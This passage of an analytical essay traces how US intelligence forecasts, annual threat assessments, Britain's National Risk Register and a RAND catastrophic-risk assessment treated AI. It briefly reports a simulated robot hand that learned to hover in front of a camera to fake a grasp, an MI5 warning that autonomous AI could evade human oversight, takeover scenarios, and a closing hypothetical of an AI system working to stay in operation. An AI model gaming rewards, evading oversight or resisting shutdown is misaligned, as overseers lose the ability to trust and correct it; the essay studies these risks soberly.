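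The pandemic entry, written seven years before Covid-19, described a new respiratory disease that could kill people "in every corner of the world in less than six months". The list also included solar storms, which shows that the Council was looking beyond its usual subjects of states and terrorists. AI's absence from this list is therefore better evidence than its absence from the 2008 tables that the Council did not see an AI catastrophe as a serious possibility, at least before 2030.

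Before starting work on this edition, the Council commissioned academics to review the previous four. The reviewers found that the reports had generally been right about the direction of change but had tended to underestimate its speed, as with China's growing power. They also asked for more discussion of crises and sudden breaks.

### 2017: too fast for economies to adjust

The next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, came out in January 2017 and named AI and automation as threats to existing industries. In the introductory letter, the Council's chairman, Gregory Treverton, explained that the Council had dropped the year from the title because a year "conveys a false precision". He also said that the Council had added a section on the next five years to make the report more useful to a new administration.

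The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* slides, which present the same edition, explain the threat in more detail. Automation and AI would change industries faster than economies could adjust, displacing workers and "limiting the usual route for poor countries to develop". Poor countries have usually developed by attracting factories with low wages, then using the income to build schools, roads and more advanced industries. If a robot in Ohio can make a shirt as cheaply as a worker in Ethiopia, a company has less reason to move its factory there.

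The slides present AI almost entirely as an economic issue. They discuss nuclear weapons and remote attacks under the heading of conflict, but they don't mention humans losing control to AI or AI causing deaths on a global scale. In the same month, the World Economic Forum published Stuart Russell's warning about superintelligence.

The Council consulted more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. But a worry that only a handful of specialists share can easily get lost among that many conversations.

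### 2021: "runaway AI"

By the time the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021, AI had become a major subject. The Council expected countries that used AI well to become more productive, which would help them pay for public services and ageing populations. It also expected the benefits to be uneven within and between countries.

The National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter gives AI its own section and covers a much wider range of harms than earlier editions did. The section gives misuse and security at least as much space as jobs. According to the chapter, AI would create some kinds of work and eliminate others. Authoritarian governments would probably use the growing supply of data to monitor and even control their populations, and companies could use fabricated video to promote a story. Opponents might feed an AI system false data to distort its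 results. Armies that adopted AI would gain strong advantages, but its spread in warfare would raise the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation".

A chart in the same chapter traces AI from 1970 to 2060, starting with narrow, single-task systems such as antilock brakes, spam filters and facial recognition and ending with artificial general intelligence. The "emergence and capability" of such general systems are unclear, according to a note. Twenty months after the report came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft a letter, explain a poem and correct a computer program. It could handle many kinds of task, though it fell well short of human abilities overall. The Council had again predicted the direction of change correctly but left little room for how quickly it would happen.

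The chapter describes AI as a potential catastrophe in its last paragraph, under the heading "Existential Risks". The Council wrote that new technology may increase the number of threats that "could damage life on a global scale", and gave four examples: runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning "anthropogenic", or caused by people.

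The passage meets the test for a catastrophic description because it connects AI with damage to life worldwide. But the Council wrote only "runaway AI" about this danger, without explaining how it might happen or why anyone should expect it. It described all such events as having a low probability but gave no figure.

The Council advised identifying the risks and preparing for them, which would provide "some resilience to exogenous shocks". Resilience is a sensible aim for a pandemic or a limited nuclear war, because survivors can rebuild, but it helps less against the permanent disaster that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. The Council had adopted the researchers' term "existential" but was still thinking of shocks from which a society recovers.

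The warning about runaway AI took up only two words at the end of a long chapter, but Vu (2021) repeated it, along with the advice to prepare, in a commentary for a Singapore university the following month. Cung Vu, a former associate director of the US Office of Naval Research Global, had moderated an online discussion of shale gas for the series' 2012 edition.

### Who advised the Council

The four dangers on the 2021 list all appear in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey. Few people outside the field of catastrophic risk still listed nanotechnology weapons among the gravest dangers in 2021, so the Council had probably drawn on that field's writing, either directly or through an adviser. The overlap on nuclear war and engineered pandemics is weak evidence of this, because many people worried about both.

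One possible route is through Jason Matheny, whom the National Intelligence Council thanked in the acknowledgements for commenting on early drafts and outlines. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, and later directed the intelligence community's research agency. But he was one of more than twenty reviewers, and the Council did not record who suggested what, so this is only a plausible explanation. None of the organisations it thanked specialised in catastrophic risk. The Council also credited James Manyika, who led the McKinsey Global Institute, a research group known for its studies of automation and employment.

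For the earlier editions, the National Intelligence Council got help on technology from other sources. For the 2008 report, it relied on the consultants William Ralston and Nick Evans of SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, and on workshops that the National Security Agency organised with another consultancy, Toffler Associates. The Council's *Global Trends 2025* project page also lists a conference on disruptive civil technologies in April 2008. The Oxford conference took place three months later, and the Council did not name any of the organisers as advisers.

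Ralston and Evans, by then at Strategic Business Insights, advised on disruptive technologies again in 2012. The National Intelligence Council also discussed its draft at Google, Facebook and Numenta, a company that tried to build machine intelligence modelled on the brain, so people who worked on AI had at least some chance to comment. On the Council's blog, the political scientist Steve Weber led a discussion of whether robots would create a "new unemployable underclass". Allan Dafoe, who later founded a centre for AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, moderated a discussion of whether the long peace between major powers would last.

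The Council could not name everyone it consulted, so other researchers on catastrophic risk may have taken part without being credited. Still, the credits fit the content. Consultants who studied which technologies would reach the market helped with editions about jobs and productivity, and a researcher who had written about extinction reviewed the edition that mentions runaway AI.

### Sixteen imagined futures

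The Council put much of its effort into scenarios, which let it describe events without claiming they were likely. The last four editions contain sixteen scenarios.

| Edition | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2025* | A World Without the West; October Surprise; BRICs' Bust-Up; Politics Is Not Always Local |
| *Global Trends 2030* | Stalled Engines; Fusion; Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle; Nonstate World |
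| *Paradox of Progress* | Islands; Orbits; Communities |
| *Global Trends 2040* | Renaissance of Democracies; A World Adrift; Competitive Coexistence; Separate Silos; Tragedy and Mobilization |

The Council built these scenarios around rivalry between countries, trade, inequality, weak governments and the environment, and none around an AI disaster. In "Nonstate World", hackers cut off electricity to several Middle Eastern cities, and an amateur biologist almost releases a deadly virus. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", climate change causes a worldwide food catastrophe, and the European Union and China lead a coalition to tackle climate change, resource depletion and poverty.

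That last scenario comes from the same 2021 edition as the phrase "runaway AI", so the Council was willing to centre a story on a global catastrophe. It may have avoided AI because it had no clear idea of what such a disaster would look like. Its audience may be another reason, since a scenario for policymakers needs decisions for them to make, and food shortages offer many more of these than human extinction does. A story about officials who noticed a dangerous system in time would also have offered such decisions, but the Council did not write one.

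### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

The Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote the reports. Gabbard abolished the group as part of a large reduction in her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, the office had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over in February 2025 and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation.

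Her office gave its reasons in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, which accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that members of a "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis. They also said it had a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security ...". The office estimated savings from several other closures and mergers, but not from this one.

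Critics saw political motives in the administration's decision to end the series. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the draft's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might now be less prepared for threats such as climate change. The day before announcing the cuts to her office, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former intelligence officials, many with ties to Democratic administrations, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff*.

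Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the draft. Gabbard's office did not quote it or say which standards it had broken. Sullivan was not neutral either, because analysts had done much of the work while he was in the White House. But the complaint that the draft contradicted the president's priorities is weak whatever the draft said, since a long-range forecast is useful to a new president partly because it may show that those priorities are wrong.

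Neither side's published argument mentions AI, and without the draft nobody outside government can tell whether the group had expanded on the two words from 2021. It had good reason to, because this would have been the first edition since the release of ChatGPT and, with the usual horizon, would have reached the mid-2040s. Some forecasters expected AI systems more capable than people well before then, so the group could no longer have justified leaving out such systems by saying they lay beyond the report's period.

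Without the group, the intelligence community had no regular public outlook that looked far enough ahead to cover catastrophic AI scenarios. It still publishes annual threat assessments, which concentrate on nearer dangers. As part of the reorganisation, Gabbard also told the community's research agency, which Matheny had once directed, to work on immediate problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

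A later president could revive the series, but probably not quickly. Straight Arrow News pointed out that analysts normally prepare each edition under one administration and publish it in the first months of the next. The 2021 edition took about three years of research. At that pace, work on a report for the president who takes office in January 2029 would have had to begin in early 2026, only months after Gabbard closed the group.

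## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessments

Gabbard had the power to close the group that wrote *Global Trends*, but the law requires the intelligence community to report to Congress on threats every year. The 2026 edition calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century". In the 2016 edition, one of Gabbard's predecessors gave AI two paragraphs, warning of accidents and unemployment.

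### A yearly statement without scores

The Director of National Intelligence presents the assessment at public hearings early in the year, alongside the heads of agencies such as the CIA and the FBI. HSToday's *U.S. Intelligence Puts Quantum on Par with AI, Expands Threat Definition* describes it as a roughly thirty-page consensus view from eighteen agencies. Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, called it an unclassified summary of a much longer classified document. He also described it as the director's chance to set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests.

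The assessment deals mainly with the coming year, so the absence of an AI catastrophe proves less here than it does in *Global Trends*.

The agencies sort threats by topic or by country and don't score them. For years the directors warned readers not to treat the order as a ranking. Coats (2019), in *2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, wrote that the order "does not necessarily indicate the relative importance" of a threat. The 2016 assessment included the same sentence, and Schneier commented that the order does indicate importance. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee in March 2026 that the order followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. A threat's position is therefore decent evidence of what an administration wanted to stress,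 but weaker evidence of what its analysts feared most.

### 2016: accidents and unemployment

The annual assessment included a separate passage on AI by February 2016 at the latest. Cyber threats had come first in 2014 and 2015, and in 2016 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, widened that category to "Cyber and Technology". His written statement, reproduced in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017), discusses AI on its first page of threats, right after internet-connected devices and well before terrorism.

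Clapper distinguished narrow systems, such as speech recognition, from general AI, which he thought was "perhaps still decades away". He then listed five consequences of using AI more widely:

- greater vulnerability to cyberattack
- difficulty in working out who was responsible for an attack
- better foreign weapons and intelligence systems
- accidents, and disputes over who is liable for them
- unemployment

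The last two could happen without an enemy. Clapper also pointed out that false data and unexpected behaviour by algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market, because so much trading was automated. An attacker might supply the false data, but an algorithm can behave unexpectedly without an attack. He also saw benefits, including automated defence of computer networks.

Those two paragraphs include three of the four framings (economic disruption, security and liability) but omit catastrophe. The World Economic Forum had printed all four on one page a year earlier. In his spoken remarks, Clapper reduced the subject to one sentence, saying AI would let computers make autonomous decisions and might "disrupt labor markets".

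The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* discussed Clapper's statement alongside the open letter against autonomous weapons that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed in 2015. Clapper didn't mention autonomous weapons in the passage. He said only that AI could help other countries improve the weapons they have.

### "Our adversaries' abilities to use AI"

SecurityWeek's *AI, IoT and Fake News Highlighted as On-going Cyber Threats* quotes a later edition, probably that of 2017, in which a list of harms begins with the same three items in the same order as in 2016. The later edition describes them as implications of "our adversaries' abilities to use AI" rather than of "broader AI deployment", the 2016 wording.

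The small edit moves the source of the threat from the deployment of AI to adversaries' abilities. An American hospital or bank that installs a faulty system was part of the problem under the earlier wording, but now matters only as a target. The new subject also fits the list less well, since a country can make itself more vulnerable to cyberattack by adopting AI carelessly, whatever its rivals can do.

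Concern about jobs lasted a little longer. According to Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community*, Clapper's successor, Coats, listed AI among technologies that could "disrupt labor markets" and expected regulation to lag behind them. He added that such technologies would let adversaries build weapons that strike "farther, faster, and harder". The assessment was probably the 2018 edition.

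In 2019 the theme was competition. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) quotes Coats's written statement on a "global race" to develop AI, which he expected to speed up the arrival of highly capable systems for particular tasks. He left technology until the end of his spoken remarks, after discussing most of the world's conflicts. In the transcript that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2019) published, he says that advances in AI and other fields are changing "our way of life", but that adversaries are investing heavily in them and will probably create new challenges to Americans' health, economy and security. By then the list of threats also included deepfakes, as Nextgov's *AI, Deepfakes and the Other Tech Threats That Vex Intel Leaders* (2019) reported.

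| Edition | Where AI appears | Harms linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First page, under "Cyber and Technology" | Cyberattacks, foreign weapons, accidents, unemployment |
| 2019 | Emerging technologies, last in the spoken remarks | A global race, rivals' investment, deepfakes |
| 2023 | Emerging technologies, beside climate change and terrorism | Disruption of business and society (new technologies in general) |
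| 2024 | Passages on technology and on repression | Chemical weapons, fake content, surveillance, economic disruption |
| 2025 | Under individual countries | Chinese fake news and hacking, Russian deepfakes and battlefield use |
| 2026 | Own heading, under "Technological Challenges" | Loss of America's lead, use in combat, autonomy |

### From a transnational issue to a rival's tool

In March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines divided threats into those from four countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and those that cross borders. She put emerging technologies in the second group, with climate change and terrorism (Haines, 2023, *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*). Fox News (2023) quoted the assessment's warning that new technologies could "disrupt" business and society and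 create "unprecedented vulnerabilities".

The 2024 edition went into more detail about AI, mostly about how governments and armed groups would use it. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the fullest comparison of the recent editions, reports that the agencies described AI in 2024 as "moving into its industrial age", with economic benefits and disruption to follow. They thought it might help someone develop new chemical weapons, or help China and Russia develop materials that would make their forces more competitive. They also expected authoritarian governments to use it to fabricate content, watch their own populations and pursue critics who had fled abroad.

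At that year's hearing, CIA director William Burns said that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Brett Holmgren of the State Department said that generative AI would make election interference easier for countries and groups with few resources.

ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) departs from the previous year's structure and sets out threats "by actor or perpetrator". Its table of contents runs from drug traffickers and Islamic extremists to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the cooperation among them. It has no heading for technology, so AI could appear only as something that one of these actors did. Nukta reported that China's army probably planned to use large language models to write fake news, imitate people online and support hacking. China also had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's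 most influential AI power by 2030. For Russia, the assessment mentioned deepfakes and the use of AI against drones in Ukraine.

Under this layout, an analyst could have raised the risk of an accident at an American company only by writing about another country. The same was true of unemployment, which Clapper had named nine years earlier.

### The March 2026 assessment

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) restored a separate chapter on technology. "Technological Challenges" has two parts, one on AI and one on quantum computing. They begin on page 12, after the coverage of drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic.

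Defense One concluded that the 2026 edition treats AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. The change since 2016 is smaller. The 2026 edition has about 350 words on AI, while Clapper's 2016 passage had about 200 and appeared on the first page.

The chapter's pairing of AI with quantum computing suggests that its main concern is competition for technological leadership. Its first sentence says that leadership in emerging technologies increasingly defines "global power and influence", and the main danger in both parts is that someone other than the United States will lead. The two technologies have little in common as present dangers, since armies already use AI in war but no country has yet built a quantum computer that can break current encryption.

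The agencies write that leading in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", which other powers' progress threatens. They call China the "most capable competitor", with plenty of skilled people, large datasets, government money and a growing number of foreign partners. They also write that only a few regions can make advanced chips, so the United States and China both treat domestic production as a priority. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut the United States off from chip technology.

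In a short passage on combat, the agencies say AI has already helped to "influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking" in recent conflicts, which they consider a significant shift in warfare. They also expect it to help design weapons, affect both attack and defence in cyberspace, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They don't name the conflicts or say how well the systems worked.

In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Mark Montgomery and Yang (2026) praised the chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". They work on cyber policy at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Their reading is only partly right, because several of the uses the agencies describe are American or could be anyone's, including one in which AI helps intelligence analysts make sense of huge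 datasets.

The link between AI and hackers that Montgomery and Yang had in mind is clearer in Gabbard's speech than in the assessment, whose section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI. In her prepared remarks to the Senate, printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she expected AI to accelerate cyber threats. Her example was an August 2025 extortion campaign in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Gabbard blamed "cyber actors" and named no country, but Defense One's account of the hearing calls the operation "China-run".

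### What happened to disinformation

The 2026 assessment mentions disinformation once, in a list of tools that Russia uses short of war, and doesn't connect it with AI. This is a striking gap after the 2024 and 2025 assessments, and others still saw a danger. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked false information second among risks for the next two years. The day before Gabbard's Senate hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

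Defense One sees a political cause for the omission. It notes that over the previous two years Republicans and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, made universities stop monitoring it and closed a State Department office that dealt with the subject. The president regards such work as censorship, which gives the agency an obvious reason to leave it out.

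The 2025 edition complicates this explanation because it also came out under Trump and Gabbard but still mentioned fake news written by Chinese language models. Perhaps analysts had drafted most of it before Gabbard took office in February 2025, or perhaps the topic was lost when the agencies reorganized the report by theme. The first seems likely to me, but I can't prove it.

### Who controls the machines

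The 2026 assessment treats AI as a hazard in itself in two sentences. In one, it says it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, which follows a list of military and intelligence uses, it calls for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before these applications are widely deployed. Both warnings apply to American systems at least as much as to Chinese ones.

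The assessment doesn't explain how people might lose control, how likely that is or what would follow. *Global Trends 2040* likewise mentions "runaway AI" without elaborating. The assessment also doesn't discuss the conflict between moving first and engineering carefully, although the agencies reported that AI was already influencing targeting in war.

Gabbard went further than the written assessment when she told both committees that people must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her phrase describes the machine itself as the threat. It could refer to a model that escapes its developers or merely to a foreign drone that picks its own targets, and she didn't say which. She told the House committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her personal views, but the phrase doesn't appear in the written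 version.

She also told the House committee that adopting AI at scale "poses serious risks", without tying the risks to any rival. Clapper had written something similar about deployment in 2016. None of these statements meets the test for a catastrophic description.

### Why the assessments look for an adversary

Intelligence agencies exist largely to find out what foreign governments and hostile groups can do and what they intend. The foreword to the 2026 assessment describes the job as early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". An AI system that fails because of a design error has capabilities but no foreign sponsor whose intentions an agency could discover. Most of the world's leading AI developers are also in the United States, so a serious accident could easily begin at an American company, outside the CIA's remit.

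Agencies across the intelligence community discuss AI in the context of threats from adversaries. Lieutenant General James Adams, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, began a statement to the House Armed Services Committee with adversaries who are modernising their armed forces, then described AI as one of the technologies transforming conflict around them.

The agencies' mission can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same assessments cover many dangers that no enemy causes. Clapper warned about the Zika virus and extreme weather in 2016, and Haines included climate change. The 2026 edition mentions outbreaks of Ebola and mpox and warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to accidental releases of pathogens. An accident with an AI system would fit the document equally well, but the edition describes only the pathogen accident in concrete terms.

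The British security service, MI5, also deals with spies and terrorists, but its head has been more direct about AI. In his annual public speech on threats in October 2025, Ken McCallum said that autonomous AI systems could one day evade human oversight. He said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood plot, but thought it would be reckless to ignore the harm AI could do, even without any intent to cause it.

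## National assessments of extreme risk in Britain and the United States

In February 2026, four months after McCallum's speech, a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of Britain's National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The new edition, published on 14 July, listed 95 risks, and AI was not one of them.

A law passed in 2022 required American officials to consider the same danger. The resulting assessment put AI beside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability for the AI risk. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey can rate AI 5 out of 7 without saying what might happen, but officials have to describe an emergency before they can score it, and they did not manage to do so for AI.

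### What the British grid requires

Each risk's position on the register's grid is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario, described quite specifically. For the next pandemic, the UK Government assumes an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. It puts the chance of this at 5–25% within five years and rates the impact as catastrophic, the highest level. For river flooding, it assumes a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A hospital manager can use such scenarios to work out how many beds or generators to have ready.

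An AI system that escapes human control is hard to assess with this procedure. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from "extensive data, modelling, and expert analysis". There is hardly any data on runaway AI. For attacks, departments have to judge the attacker's intent. That might work for a criminal who uses AI, but experts disagree about whether a machine could have harmful aims of its own.

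### Why AI became a chronic risk

The register included AI by August 2023. In the foreword to that year's edition, the government wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and bringing opportunities and "a number of risks". It listed AI systems and capabilities as a chronic risk, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. Professional Security, a British trade magazine, called it a shame that the government had not updated its account of such serious risks.

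The Cabinet Office, the department that runs the register, reserved the grid for acute risks (distinct events that need an emergency response). It left out chronic risks because it wanted to keep the register usable for emergency planners and thought chronic risks needed a separate process.

In August 2023, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework for how the government should understand and respond to AI risks. They wrote for a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute and for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works with governments on extreme risks. One co-author, Shahar Avin, worked at the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

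The separate process led to the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published on 8 July 2025. It was the government's first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks, and covers 26 of them under seven themes. Its entry on AI is four pages long, the same length as the one on climate change. The entry's title, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", is broad enough for all four framings. The analysis treats the dominance of global technology companies as a separate risk, whereas the World Economic Forum had discussed it in its 2024 chapter on AI.

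Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the answer that Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, gave to the parliamentary question on 25 February 2026. He said that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI Risk Register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Emergency planners won't find those scenarios in the National Risk Register.

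The word "chronic" also implies gradual harm. Yet a week after Jarvis's answer, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" in AI, with transformative effects on national security (Parallel Parliament). Progress that fast could presumably cause some harm suddenly.

Other chronic risks have acute counterparts on the grid. Climate change, for example, has separate acute entries for floods and heatwaves. AI has no acute entry of its own, and the closest entries are those for cyber attacks.

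### How AI affects other scores

The 2026 register has seven new risks, according to Defence Online (2026). They include interference in democracy, a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* noted that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the update, said AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

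AI can therefore affect the grid without appearing on it. At each update, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, make the acute ones worse. This rule is sensible, but readers can't see its effect in the published scores. For example, if a department puts the chance of a serious cyber attack on the water supply at 3% within two years, the likelihood score is 3. If better AI tools then raise the chance to 6%, the score becomes 4. If further improvements raise it to 20%, the score stays at 4, because that band runs from 5% to 25%. A reader would see the first increase but not that AI had caused it, and wouldn't see the second, even though the risk had more than tripled.

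The approach works best if AI mostly makes familiar dangers worse. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to "amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". But the forecast period has ended, and loss of control over AI does not fit well under any entry on the grid.

British officials have turned to scenarios without scores for the years ahead. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office first developed in 2023. There are now five scenarios, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In the mildest, AI progresses slowly and causes less disruption than people expect. In the most dramatic, progress accelerates sharply, the economy grows strongly, many workers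 lose their jobs and AI poses "severe risks". Officials can test a policy against all five without agreeing on which is most likely. But unlike a place on the grid, a scenario doesn't help them decide whether to spend money on AI risks instead of flood defences.

### A law about catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a large defence bill, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. It defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, a narrower definition than Bostrom and Cirkovic's, which also covers permanent ruin that people survive.

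The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks over the next 30 years. Their first report was due within a year, with another every ten years after that. Congress asked for expert estimates of the combined risk from all threats, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It also asked for estimates for each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

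The act lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", but it doesn't name AI. The researchers who did the work chose AI to represent emerging technologies, and covered synthetic biology in their chapter on pandemics. A commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, wrongly includes AI among the six areas that Congress requested.

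Those researchers worked at RAND, which runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on 31 October 2024, ten months after the law's deadline. RAND's head was Jason Matheny, the former Oxford researcher who had commented on drafts of *Global Trends 2040*. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, thank him for his advice and cite his paper on human extinction. Despite this connection, their chapter on AI is not alarming.

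### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

Willis and colleagues reviewed the published research on each threat and asked the same questions about all six. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, such as control over one's own life. A disaster with few deaths could therefore count as catastrophic if it stopped society from functioning. A slow disaster could also count, and they gave the spread of AI through critical infrastructure as an example.

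| Threat | What the assessment says about likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear for the eruptions, limited for their global effects |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
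| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The range of estimates for nuclear war is so wide that it is almost useless, though it does show planners that experts disagree. For AI, the assessment cites surveys in which the typical researcher put the chance of a disastrous outcome at between 2% and 5%. It treats these figures as a record of opinion and leaves them out of the comparison.

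The assessment gives two reasons for not relying entirely on probabilities. Several of the threats have few or no precedents, and structured interviews with experts would not make up for that. The threats also come from such different processes that listing their probabilities together would be misleading, because an astronomer's figure for asteroids and an AI researcher's guess would look equally reliable. The summary contains no estimate of the combined risk, although the act had called for one.

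### "Like pouring gas on a fire"

Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid hitting the Earth, AI has no physical effect of its own. It could contribute to a catastrophe by helping people who want to cause one or by influencing important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

Their example of the second problem is a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. A person watching through a camera rewarded it for success. Because the reward depended on what the person saw, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

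The assessment then applies this reasoning to the other threats:

- In a nuclear crisis, a faulty AI system might tell a leader that enemy missiles were on their way, and the leader might retaliate. The authors thought this much likelier than an AI launching weapons by itself.
- Researchers had altered a drug-discovery program to favour toxic molecules, and it designed new chemical weapons. The same kind of tool might help someone design a pathogen, but they would still have to make it.
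- An attacker could send out fake discount offers that persuade households to use electricity at peak times, causing blackouts that affect hospitals.

These are misuse and accident scenarios, closer to the World Economic Forum's 2024 chapter than to Yudkowsky's argument. The assessment still meets the test for a catastrophic description, because it connects AI with nuclear war and pandemics that could kill on a global scale. It also has a section on AI taking over.

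### Thirty years without "compelling evidence"

Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover "could occur in the next 30 years", and thought its likelihood over a century unknowable. They wrote that even if people lost control of a highly capable AI, it was unclear what the system would then do to cause a catastrophe. They called existing accounts "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". They also found too little evidence that AI would push the other dangers to a globally catastrophic level within 30 years.

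It is fair to ask for a clear account of how the harm would happen, but a lack of evidence does not show that the danger is small. The assessment states that low confidence is "not a proxy for low probability". If the chance of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain, so is the chance of 30 safe years. One of the assessment's tables lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, while the text says that the uncertainty makes any change hard to determine.

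Their judgement also dates from 2024, when they could still cite researchers who expected progress to slow soon. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was writing that the most advanced systems had "already transformed fields such as software development and cybersecurity". This makes it much harder to doubt what AI can do, though it doesn't show how a capable system would cause a catastrophe. The next report under the act isn't due until December 2033.

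The assessment cited President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told several departments to examine what AI could do to critical sectors and required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Should AI have a score?

Officials in both countries had no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and no agreed account of what one would look like. The lack of an agreed account is probably the harder problem. The British grid includes nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although no such war has ever happened, because people broadly agree on what a nuclear explosion does. "AI catastrophe", by contrast, might mean a false missile warning, a model that spreads across the internet, or a century in which people slowly lose their say over how the world is run.

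According to PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, one study concluded that AI probably posed a higher global catastrophic and existential risk than pandemics, supervolcanoes or solar flares. It also found AI the hardest of the four to predict, so a government that published such a ranking would have the weakest evidence for its most alarming result.

There are also practical reasons to leave AI unscored. The UK Government wants its register to be a "cause-agnostic basis for planning", because many emergencies have the same consequences. A hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system caused the blackout. A detailed scenario can also mislead. Before 2023, the government based the register's pandemic scenario on a flu-like illness, but after Covid-19 it decided that it needed several varied scenarios. An official AI scenario written in 2023 might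 have been about deepfakes and chatbots, and would have become outdated.

But the right response to an emergency sometimes depends on its cause. If an AI system were working to stay in operation, somebody would need to know which data centres to shut down and who had the authority to do it, and a stock of generators would not help with that.

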